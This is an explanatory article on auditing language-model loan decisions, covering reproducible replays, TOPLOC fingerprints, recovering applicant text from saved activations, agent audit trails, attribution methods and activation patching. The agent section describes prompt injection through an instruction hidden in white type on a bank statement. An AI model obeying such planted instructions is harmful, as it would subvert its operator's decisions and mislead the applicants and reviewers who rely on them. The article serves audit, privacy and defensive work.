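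To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights. The software always chose the highest-scoring token, so nothing was drawn at random. The model still produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

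Rounding is less likely to change the answer when a mortgage model outputs a single letter than when it writes out its reasoning first, because one changed word early in the reasoning can lead to a different argument. But if the scores for approval and refusal are nearly equal, rounding could still change a single-letter answer, and applicants may well contest these borderline refusals. The bank can at least store the two scores, which takes a few bytes. If approval scored far below refusal in the original run but above it in the replay, something other than rounding has probably changed.

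Thinking Machines solves this by keeping the order of addition the same whatever the size of the batch. Its engineers rewrote the three operations that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention), and all 1,000 texts then came out identical. The reproducible software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first reproducible version and 42 seconds after the engineers improved the attention step. A bank with few applications could instead process them one at a time, always in the same way.

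Either method works only on the same type of processor with the same software. Ong and colleagues list several other causes of numerical differences, including the graphics processor model, the version of its supporting software, the implementation of attention, and how engineers divide a large network among processors. A replay record should name all of them. Even with such a record, the bank may have trouble finding a working machine of the right type years later.

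### Checking a replay against a compact fingerprint

If a replay produces slightly different activations, the cause may be rounding, or the bank may have run a different model. An ordinary hash of the original activations cannot distinguish these cases, because even a tiny rounding difference changes the whole hash. Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC to tolerate rounding. It is meant for customers who pay a company to run a particular open model and want to know that the company has not substituted a cheaper one or added hidden instructions.

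TOPLOC records the 128 largest values in the last layer's activations, once for the prompt and once for every 32 tokens of output. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The software encodes the values and their positions in the coefficients of a polynomial to produce a fingerprint. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full last-layer activations of 32 tokens in Llama 3.1-8B, the smallest model tested. A loan decision with a one-letter answer would need two fingerprints, or about half a kilobyte.

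To check a fingerprint, someone with the weights runs the stated model over the recorded prompt and output in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the output again. The checker then compares the large values from this pass with those in the fingerprint. Each value has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a set of digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average.

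In tests across different processors and versions of attention, honest runs never had more than 28 mismatched exponents, while runs of the wrong model had at least 125. A hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement produced at least 95 mismatches, and a short one to praise tacos produced at least 67. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. However, they set their limits after examining error statistics from some of the same runs, so perfect accuracy on new models and processors would be stronger evidence.

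A matching fingerprint is good evidence that the stated model processed the recorded text, but it does not prove that this model chose the answer. Ong and colleagues concede that a company could let a cheap model write the output and then run the expensive one over it to obtain a valid fingerprint. If the loan decision is a single letter, the checker can largely rule this out by looking at which letter the stated model gives the highest probability. The method may also miss small changes, such as a minor edit to the prompt or light retraining of the model, and it separates 16-bit from 8-bit arithmetic only by a narrow margin. Missing a small edit could matter in a lending dispute, because the parties may disagree about a single altered sentence in the template.

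The date of a fingerprint also needs proof, because a dishonest operator could rewrite an application after a complaint, run the model on the new text and produce a valid fingerprint for it. Lodging each fingerprint with an outside party at the time of the decision would prevent this. Cryptographic proofs of the entire computation offer stronger guarantees but are currently far too slow. Ong and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds to prove a single computation by a 13-billion-parameter model. At one computation per token, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days.

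### Recovering an application from saved activations

Activations look like meaningless numbers, so an operator might think it could store them without storing anything about the applicant. The toy network seems to support this idea. When debts are 20,000, incomes of 10,000 and 20,000 give the same activations, so nobody could recover the income from them.

Language models lose far less information about their input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under conditions they argue modern models meet, two different texts almost certainly give different activations at the final token. For any two texts, they treat the distance between the resulting activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough that it is zero either for all possible weights or only for a vanishingly small set of them.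 They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights for which the distance is not zero. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of falling in the exceptional set, and the paper shows that ordinary training does not move them into it. Because the proof assumes exact arithmetic, they also compared 100,000 real texts in pairs, about five billion comparisons for each model, and found no two with the same activations.

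They then built SIPIT, a program that recovers the text from the stored activations. The activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the program can recover the tokens in order. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the stored activations, fixes that token, and moves on to the second. It uses a mathematical guide to pick the most likely candidates, so it doesn't have to try the whole vocabulary. On GPT-2, a small, early language model, it recovered every token in 100 texts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds per text on average. It also recovered all of 50 ten-token texts from compressed versions of two models with seven and eight billion parameters.

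Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search method on GPT-2's last layer. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly, and 97.5% with more steps and up to 10,000 candidates per position instead of 2,000. The mistakes were mostly in common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. An intruder could tell which recoveries had failed without seeing the original, because a wrong token leaves a mismatch with the stored activations. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that these activations are as sensitive as the text.

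Both methods require the model's weights and the activations for every position at one layer. The weights of an open model like Gemma are publicly available. Saving only the final token's activations gives more protection for now. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that those activations identify the whole text, but they leave finding an efficient way to recover it to future work. Outputs reveal less than activations do. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) reports that no earlier method could reliably recover an input from a model's output text or scores alone. Its own method uses the scores to recover natural texts of up to 17 tokens. A TOPLOC fingerprint contains too few values for the position-by-position searches, but someone who already knows most of an application could use it to test guesses about the rest.

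Nikolaou and colleagues argue that storing activations is in effect storing the user's words and should carry the same data-protection duties. This is their own reading of the law, but it fits the GDPR, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Activations filed under an application number meet that definition even if nobody can turn them back into text. The recovery results matter most when a bank removes the number and treats the activations as anonymous, because the recovered text may include a name, an income and a county. A bank that deletes an application but keeps its activations still holds the information in the application.

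Saved activations can also reveal information that was not in the application. Tripathy and Buckmann found a hidden difference between the two groups of names, so an archive of activations might let someone sort applicants by presumed ethnicity, even if the bank never asked about it.

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for its purpose, and the logging duties described earlier do not cover activations. Under a sensible policy, the bank would keep encrypted replay records for as long as an applicant can bring a claim. It would save activations only for disputed decisions and a small audit sample, and delete them when the dispute or audit ends. If its software is reproducible, the bank can wait until it receives a complaint to generate the activations.

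### Systems that act over many steps

So far the model has received one text and given one answer. Lenders could also use an agent, a system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out through a series of actions. A lending agent might read an application, request a credit report, have a second model summarise the bank statements, look up the lending policy and send a recommendation to a loan officer. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that errors compound over such a sequence. They also list audit trails too poor for forensic review as one way that agents fail.

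Suppose the second model misreads an income of 30,000 as 3,000. The final model receives the wrong figure and, given that figure, rightly recommends refusal. Its activations would show that low income drove the result, and replaying the final step would confirm this. Reviewers would find the mistake only by comparing the summary with the bank statements. The bank therefore has to keep every intermediate document exactly as the next model received it.

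The record also has to include each tool call (a request the agent sends to another program), with the reply and the time. A credit agency may return a different score next month, so repeating the request may not recreate the decision. Repeating calls may also do harm, for example by logging a second credit search or sending the applicant another letter. A replay should therefore give the model the stored replies instead of making the calls again. It should also start each step from the recorded inputs, because a single token changed by rounding could otherwise change what the agent does next.

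Some of the text an agent reads may come from people who want to influence it. Language models do not reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from instructions hidden in a document, a weakness known as prompt injection. Syed and colleagues cite a test with 1,054 cases in which such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4. An applicant could hide an instruction in white type on a bank statement, where a loan officer would not notice it. To find the instruction later, an investigator needs both the page and the text that the software extracted from it. The investigator also needs the agent's memory, the notes it carries from one session to the next. Syed and colleagues warn that one person's details can surface in another person's case.

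The record of a human approval needs more than a name and a time. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue and automation bias among the problems of systems that keep a human in the loop. A record that an officer clicked "confirm" does not establish whether the officer considered the case or accepted the recommendation without reading it. A fuller record would include what the screen displayed, how long the officer had it open, which documents they looked at and any changes they made. The bank cannot recover any of this by rerunning the model.

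## Measuring how much each input affected the output

The toy bank's refused applicant scored 0 and needed 1. When the bank reruns the network, each of the three changes mentioned earlier adds exactly one point:

- In district 0, h2 falls from 2 to 1, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1.
- With income half a unit higher, at 35,000, h1 rises to 1.5, and the score is 3 − 2 = 1.
- With debts a third of a unit lower, at about 16,667, h1 is 1.33 and h2 is 1.67, and the score is 2.67 − 1.67 = 1.

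Each of these is a counterfactual, a statement of what the network's output would have been if a particular factor had been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as explanations under the GDPR to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. These aims may require different counterfactuals. Someone contesting the refusal needs to know about the district, but the debts are more useful to know about when planning to reapply.

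A mix of changes would also have produced an approval, for example an extra 2,500 of income together with 1,667 off the debts. A bank that wants to report the smallest sufficient change must therefore decide how to measure size. In money, the cut in debts is smaller than the rise in income, but as a proportion both are exactly a sixth.

### When rerunning the network is enough

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued against tracing the flow of information on the basis of two requirements for an explanation. It should be local, identifying what mattered in this particular case. It should also have "counterfactual faithfulness". For example, if a bank blames a loan refusal on low income, the same applicant with a higher income should get the loan. Anyone who can run the network can check both requirements by altering inputs slightly and comparing the explanation's predictions with the actual outputs.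 A regulator could measure how often a bank's explanations are right without seeing the network's weights, so the bank would keep its trade secrets.

This method works only if someone can vary the factor realistically. That is easy in the toy network, but harder with real applications. If an auditor makes an applicant ten years older and leaves the employment history alone, the result may be a 55-year-old in a first job. Few or no such cases would have appeared in the training data, so the network's output may be a poor guide to how it treats real older applicants. Written applications can also contain the same information more than once. If the text gives both a county and a postcode, changing only the county may have no effect because the model can still infer the location from the postcode. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that location made no difference.

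The relevant terms must also be known in advance, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues concede that in litigation these terms often emerge only afterwards. A rejected job applicant might allege that the system marks applicants down for career gaps due to parental leave, which nobody thought to label when building it. The group suggests that the parties could agree on a stand-in for the missing term, or that engineers could quickly train a detector for it. Courts also have precedent for drawing inferences against a party that should have had the information.

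Finally, someone has to measure whether inputs act as proxies for protected characteristics. Setting n to 0 proves that the district affected the output, but it doesn't show whether district 1 is home mainly to one ethnic group. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that the law must let operators collect data on protected characteristics, and must restrict its use to testing the system.

Their argument holds up well for a named input that can vary independently of the others. When it fails because the factor has no name or the data is missing, looking inside the network does not easily solve the problem, since an analyst who wants to find ethnicity in the activations usually also needs examples labelled with ethnicity. The network's internal calculations are more useful when there are too many inputs to vary one by one, as in an application of a thousand tokens. Researchers then use these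 calculations to compute attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to the output.

### Gradients, baselines and legal comparators

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes when each input changes slightly. Near the refused applicant, both ReLUs receive positive totals and pass them on unchanged, so the toy network reduces to

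score = 2(i − d) − (d + n − 1) = 2i − 3d − n + 1.

The gradient is therefore (2, −3, −1) for income, debts and district. Software computes it for all inputs in a single backward pass, which works through the layers from the output to the inputs.

This applicant needed one more point, and dividing 1 by each rate gives the changes of a half, a third and one listed above. The calculation works because no ReLU switches on or off during these changes. For an applicant in the same district who earns 10,000 and owes 20,000, h1 stays at zero when income changes slightly. The gradient for income is therefore zero, even though an income of 35,000 would bring approval. A bank that relied on the gradient would tell this person that income did not matter.

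Multiplying each rate by the applicant's value for that input gives the "gradient times input", which is (6, −6, −1). These numbers add up to −1, but the score is 0, so they can't be read as shares of the score. The difference of 1 comes from the bias in h2, which does not depend on any input.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a method whose scores do add up, integrated gradients. The analyst chooses a baseline, which is another set of inputs, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. For each input,

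attribution = (applicant's value − baseline value) × (average gradient along the line).

The attributions always sum to the applicant's score minus the baseline's score, a property known as completeness.

Suppose every input is zero in the baseline. A fraction t of the way along the line, income, debts and district are 3t, 2t and t. The total in h1 is 3t − 2t = t, so this unit is active from the start. The total in h2 is 2t + t − 1, which is positive only once t passes 1/3. Income has a gradient of 2 throughout, so its attribution is 3 × 2 = 6. Debts have a gradient of −2 for the first third of the line and −3 for the rest, which averages −2.67, so their attribution is 2 × −2.67 = −5.33. The district has a gradient of 0 for the first third and −1 for the rest, so its attribution is −0.67. The three attributions should sum to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's,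 and they do, since both scores are 0 and the sum is 0.

If the baseline is instead the same applicant in district 0, only n changes along the line, so the district receives −1 and the other inputs receive 0. Both calculations correctly divide up a difference in output, but the first measures it from an imaginary person with no income, no debts and an address in district 0, and the second from an otherwise identical applicant across the district boundary.

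SHAP, another widely used method, is also complete. It switches the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each input causes. In practice, it usually also averages over many baselines drawn from the training data. With the single all-zero baseline, it gives the toy applicant's three inputs scores of 4, −3.5 and −0.5.

| Method and baseline | Income | Debts | District | Sum |
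|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, no baseline | 6 | −6 | −1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, all zeros | 6 | −5.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| SHAP, all zeros | 4 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, same applicant in district 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, approved applicant in district 1 with income of 40,000 and debts of 20,000 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Choosing a baseline means choosing a legal comparator. A claim of direct discrimination typically compares the claimant with someone in the same position apart from the protected characteristic, and the fourth row makes the same kind of comparison for district. The commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed. If the bank draws its comparator from successful applicants in district 1, as in the last row, the explanation attributes the result entirely to income and none of it to district.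 The arithmetic is still correct, so an applicant or court that receives attribution scores needs to know the baseline and who chose it.

For language models, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggested a baseline in which the numbers for every token are zero, which matches no actual text. A second version of the application is an easier baseline to interpret, but it may have a different number of tokens. *XU-RS* (2026) addresses this problem in medical questions, where adding a test result shifts all the later text. The method lines up the unchanged passages and gives both versions the positions of the original. It then checks that the comparison text still produces the same value as in a normal run. If the values differ, the attributions no longer explain the difference between the two prompts as the model normally processes them.

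### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, needs no baseline. It starts with the output score and shares it among the units of the layer below, then shares each unit's portion among the units below that, until it reaches the inputs. The basic rule divides a unit's portion in proportion to what each input contributed to its total:

share of input k = (weight × value of k) ÷ (the unit's total) × (the unit's portion).

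The toy network's score is 0, which can't be split proportionally, but we can start one step lower, with the contributions of 2 from h1 and −2 from h2. The total in h1 was 3 − 2 = 1, so income receives 3/1 × 2 = 6 and debts receive −2/1 × 2 = −4. The total in h2 was 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so debts receive another −2, the district receives −1, and the bias receives +1. Overall, income receives 6, debts −6 and the district −1. These values are the same as gradient times input, but the bias now accounts for the missing 1.

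Transformers need extra rules because an attention head multiplies the proportions it assigns to earlier tokens by the information it takes from them, and both depend on the text. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers also left the feedforward blocks out of the redistribution. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived rules for all these parts. Their method splits the portion being redistributed equally between the proportions and the information, and works back through the step that turns comparisons into proportions. That step needs a bias term because a head that finds no differences between tokens still spreads its attention evenly, and no token is responsible for that. A rival method, CP-LRP, treats the proportions as fixed and sends the whole portion through the information.

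If a method splits the credit for each multiplication equally between the two numbers multiplied, the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes 2 × 3 first, the 4 receives 12 and the others 6 each. If it computes 3 × 4 first, the 2 receives 12 and the others 6 each. The two networks give identical outputs for every input but get different explanations. The researchers then trained a small attention network on handwritten digits and arranged its multiplications in both ways. The AttnLRP scores of the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave the same scores for both. In a dispute, two experts could load the same model in software that orders the multiplications differently and report different main factors.

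### Why attention weights are a poor guide

Attention proportions can't replace these measurements, because they don't show how the information affects the answer. The head described earlier puts 0.7 of its attention on the credit-score band and 0.3 on the county. Suppose that, at full strength, the information from the credit-score token would raise the score for approval by 0.1 and the information from the county would lower it by 2. The head then adds 0.07 for the credit score and subtracts 0.6 for the county, so the county has the larger effect despite receiving less attention.

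Achtibat and colleagues add that attention is not specific to an answer, so the same proportions would have to explain both why the model might approve and why it might refuse. The proportions also leave out the feedforward layers, where researchers have found that models store much of their factual knowledge. Attention rollout multiplies the proportions across layers to trace information back to the input, but it omits the feedforward layers too. Papers from 2019 had already disputed using attention as an explanation, and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) cites them when it describes attention-based attribution as simple but often unreliable.

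### How the methods perform in tests

An attribution method that ranked the toy applicant's inputs only by size would put income first, debts second and the district third. The list would look sensible, but it would be the same for any network. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that detects such methods by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, usually starting with the layers nearest the output, and computing the attributions again to see whether they change. This matters for images because, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains, a map that only traces the edges of objects can look convincing even if it has nothing to do with the decision. A companion check retrains the network on data with shuffled labels.

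Two established methods for images, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the random-weight check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a more recent failure by its own variant of relevance propagation, whose explanations barely changed when the researchers randomised the last three feedforward layers of the image network VGG16. The explanations from two other new methods changed more than those from any established method they tested. The paper also warns that the check has important shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats both checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the question at hand.

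A more demanding test is whether the scores predict how removing an input changes the output. You et al. masked one token at a time in film reviews from two datasets, SST (short excerpts) and IMDB (long reviews), and recorded how much the output of BERT, a small language model from 2018, changed. They used this method, which they call leave-one-out, as the reference. They also ran a deletion test, removing more and more tokens in order of importance. Its score is the difference between the results of removing the least important tokens first and removing the most important first, so higher is better.

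| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion test, SST | Deletion test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Integrated gradients and attention rollout scores were almost unrelated to the effects of removing single tokens (leave-one-out). Relevance propagation did better, but its best correlation was only 0.52, so it could still often list the wrong factors. On the long reviews, it beat leave-one-out by a wide margin in the deletion test, probably because long reviews repeat their verdict and removing any one word changes little. An auditor who changes one phrase of an application at a time faces the same problem.

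Removing tokens also produces text unlike the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for those changes. Gradients tend to fail the first condition, and deletion tests tend to fail the second. The paper proposes training models on partly masked text from the start, but this does not help a bank that already has its model.

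Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, ran a larger comparison on two more recent models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested eight attribution methods, including attention, gradients, integrated gradients and one of their own, along with a control that gave each word a random score. Their test blanks out words at random, keeping each with a probability that depends on its attribution score, and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the scores are good, keeping the high-scoring words should preserve the output (sufficiency), and blanking them out should disrupt it (comprehensiveness).

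Huang and Chan first found a flaw in an earlier version of this test. A method that gave every word a high score kept more words and so did better. On film reviews, the random control had a sufficiency of 0.132 and integrated gradients only 0.089, because the random control kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients 18. They rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words.

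After this correction, every real method beat the random control on average sufficiency. The real methods scored between 0.459 and 0.505 on one model, against 0.427 for random scores, and between 0.419 and 0.467 on the other, against 0.365. The advantage appeared only when the test kept more than about half the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. A wrong order would be serious for a refusal notice, which may list only four reasons. The results were worse on comprehensiveness. On one model, all eight methods scored between 0.490 and 0.520, and the random control scored 0.499. Huang and Chan's own method had the best comprehensiveness score on both models, but its lead on this model was small.

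Relevance propagation was not among the eight, but it did well in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which examined 60 cases where language models had failed at tasks such as following instructions or writing code. In one test, altering the tokens that AttnLRP and CP-LRP scored highest led to a fix in every case, after an average of 1.7 and 2.0 tokens respectively, while the plain gradient sometimes failed. This suggests that the two methods can find a few tokens that change an answer, but it doesn't establish that the rest of their rankings are right. Contrastive attribution explains why a model gave one answer instead of another, so a bank could use it on the gap between the scores for A and B in a mortgage decision.

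When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the input can affect the answer through that reasoning. For example, a model might write that the applicant has too much debt, and then refuse because of that sentence. Attributing the refusal directly to the application can miss this effect. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links each generated token to earlier ones and combines the links into a graph. In tests on two models with eight billion parameters and two sets of questions, the graphs outperformed direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

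### What attribution scores cannot settle

Better methods may fix some of these failures, but one has a mathematical cause. Suppose a network's only input is income, and it gives the applicant a score of 6 and the baseline a score of 0. Any complete method, meaning one whose attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, must give income an attribution of 6. That attribution is the same whether the score rises steadily with income or peaks at 8 and is already falling when it reaches the applicant's income, even though a higher income would help the applicant in the first case and hurt them in the second.

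*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extends this to networks with many inputs. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a network adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. For any two opposite ways the output might respond to an input near the applicant, there are two networks that respond in those ways but get the same attribution for that input. Someone who sees only the attribution can therefore do no better than guess which way the output responds. The proof assumes that the networks are flexible enough to bend outside the applicant's neighbourhood, as ordinary ReLU networks are.

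A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether trained networks cause these problems in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested small networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They checked whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output depended on the feature at all. They found the true answers by running each network 20 times with the feature shifted by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The choice of baseline also affected the results, and they saw no way to know the right one in advance.

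*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features, which are directions in a model's activations, with the effects of pushing the activations along each direction. The size of the scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects. The sign of a score, positive or negative, had no significant relation to the sign of the effect. A bank writing a refusal letter needs the correct sign to tell whether a factor counted for or against the applicant.

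*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs move together, as income and savings do, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a bank trains two equally accurate networks, one relying more on income and the other more on savings. A faithful ranking puts income first for one network and savings first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Declaring a tie avoids the conflict but leaves the ranking incomplete. This is less of a problem for an individual refusal, because the explanation has to be faithful only to the network that made the decision. But a bank that retrains its model every month may find that its stated reasons change while its decisions hardly do.

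Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which supports the approach of Doshi-Velez and colleagues. They also calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the question is whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five runs at random values would detect such an effect with a probability of 92%, and would never detect one that doesn't exist. With ten inputs that may act together, the number of runs needed rises to about 20,000.

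The formula doesn't carry over directly to text, but the number of runs grows in a similar way. Removing each token of a thousand-token application takes a thousand runs, which is practical for one disputed refusal but not for a million routine decisions. Removing every pair of tokens, to catch facts that appear twice, takes almost half a million runs. Attribution can shorten this work by suggesting which phrases to test. The bank can then rewrite those phrases, separately and together, and rerun the model to see whether the answer changes.

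## Changing internal values to find what caused the output

A bank can rewrite an application and rerun the model to find out that the district affected a refusal, but this doesn't show which internal calculation produced the effect. That calculation can matter in a dispute, where the bank might claim that its model uses the district only to check for fraud, or an applicant might suspect a factor that no single phrase in the application contains. Researchers test such claims by changing values inside the network partway through a run, using the same hooks that copy activations.

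### Replacing one activation

The main technique is activation patching, which replaces an activation with the value it had in another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the steps. For the toy bank's refused applicant, they are:

1. Choose a second input that differs from the first in one respect. Here it is the same applicant in district 0.
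2. Run the network on this second input (the source) and save the activations, which are h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and h3 = 0. The score is 1.
3. Run the network on the refused application (the destination). The activations are 1, 2 and 1, and the score is 0.
4. Run the refused application again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value and let the network finish the calculation.
5. Compare the scores, then repeat with the other activations.

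Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a share of the gap between the two original runs:

patching effect = (patched score − destination score) ÷ (source score − destination score).

Giving h2 its value from district 0 changes the score to 2 − 1 = 1. The effect is 1, and the refusal becomes an approval. Giving h3 its value from district 0 leaves the score at 0, so the effect is 0. The district therefore affected the decision through h2.

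Patching h1 also has no effect, because h1 is 1 in both runs, even though h1 contributes two points to the score. Patching finds only the parts that carry the difference between the two inputs. If the source is someone with the same debts and district who earns 40,000, patching h1 has an effect of 1 and patching h2 has none. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one about which country Angela Merkel leads and one about which country Joe Biden leads. Swapping activations between them reveals the parts that deal with the person, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country. An expert who reports a patching result in court must therefore say which source they used, just as they must state the baseline of an attribution.

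### Comparison with the but-for test

Lawyers commonly test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. For the toy bank, the question is whether the applicant would have got the loan but for the district. Patching h2 answers the narrower question of whether the refusal would have stood if h2 had taken its district 0 value and the other hidden units had stayed the same. It would not have, so h2 is a but-for cause of the refusal.

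The source and destination differ only in district, so only the district can have changed h2. Suppose the bank had instead used an applicant in district 1 with debts of 10,000 as the source. The value of h2 would also be 1, and patching it would bring the same approval, but the difference in h2 would come from the debts. The two experiments have different legal meanings, even though they patch the same value into the same unit.

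The but-for test also gives odd results when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. In a textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire was necessary, so under a strict but-for test, neither person who started one is liable. American courts have generally avoided this result, for example by asking whether each fire was a substantial factor.

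A network's output can also have two causes that are each enough to produce it. Suppose a lender's network has one unit that detects missed payments and another that detects heavy debts, and it refuses an application whenever either is active. If an applicant activates both, patching in the value from an approved application for only one unit doesn't change the refusal, but patching both produces an approval. Neither unit is a but-for cause on its own, so a lender that listed only but-for causes would have no reasons to put in its refusal letter.

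Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in the opposite direction in such cases. If the lender copies either active warning from the refused run into the approved run, the approval becomes a refusal, so each warning is sufficient on its own. In a network that refuses only when both warnings are active, removing either warning from the refused run changes the refusal to an approval, but adding one warning to the approved run changes nothing. An expert who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a cause.

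### Choosing the replacement value

Researchers do not always take the replacement from another run. In an ablation, they remove a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average. For the refused applicant, the choice of value changes both the size of the effect and the decision:

| Replacement | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Refused |
| h2 from the same applicant in district 0 (value 1) | 1 | Approved |
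| h2 set to zero | 2 | Approved |
| h2 set to its average among all applicants (suppose this is 1.5) | 0.5 | Refused |
| h3 from the same applicant in district 0 (value 0) | 0 | Refused |

Setting h2 to zero removes the effect of the debts as well as that of the district. It also leaves h1 at 1 and h2 at 0, which is impossible for an applicant with an income of 30,000. At that income, h1 can equal 1 only if the debts are 20,000, and h2 is then at least 1 in either district.

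Impossible combinations of values can have effects that no real input would produce. Suppose everyone who applies to the bank owes at least 10,000, and the network has another unit, g = ReLU(h3 − h2), with a weight of −5 in the score. In district 1, h2 equals the debts and is never below 1, and in district 0, h3 is 0, so g is zero for every real applicant and never affects a decision. But if an analyst sets h2 to zero for the refused applicant and leaves h3 at 1, g becomes 1 and the score falls to 2 − 5 = −3. The analyst would conclude that h2 had been helping the applicant, when it had been lowering the score.

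Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that setting activations to zero gave noisy results in a real model. They point out that zero is arbitrary and that later parts of the network may depend on an activation having its usual average. Using the average instead avoids that problem but can also be unnatural. If half the applicants live in each district, the average of h3 is 0.5, a value that no applicant has.

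Another method is to add random noise to the numbers that represent key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Earlier researchers had used noise and concluded that GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle feedforward layers. With noise, Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak was only a half to a fifth as high, though on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. In a smaller version of GPT-2, noise made one attention head look harmful to a task that it helps with. They suspect that noise breaks the network's normal workings, but call their evidence for this tentative. They recommend swapping words, so a bank following their advice would change an income of "30,000" to "40,000"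 and leave the rest of the application alone.

Even then, the patched run combines activations from two applications, perhaps in a way that no single application would produce. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that unnatural activations can produce spurious effects, and recommend trying several sets of prompts. An operator can also look for a realistic change to the application that has the same effect as the patch. If there is none, the patch is weak evidence about how the model treats real applicants.

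The measured effect of a patch also depends on how the analyst measures the output. In the mortgage experiment described earlier, the model could answer only A or B. If a patch moves the gap between their scores from −1 to 1, the probability of approval rises from 27% to 73%. If it moves the gap by the same amount from 4 to 6, the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the gap for this reason, but they note that it can mislead. Suppose the gap is −3 for a refused application and 3 for the approved source. A patch that merely disrupts the model might bring the gap to 0, which the formula would score as an effect of 0.5. The patch would seem to have restored half the approval, although it carried over nothing useful from the approved application. They therefore advise checking each answer's score separately.

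### Following one path at a time

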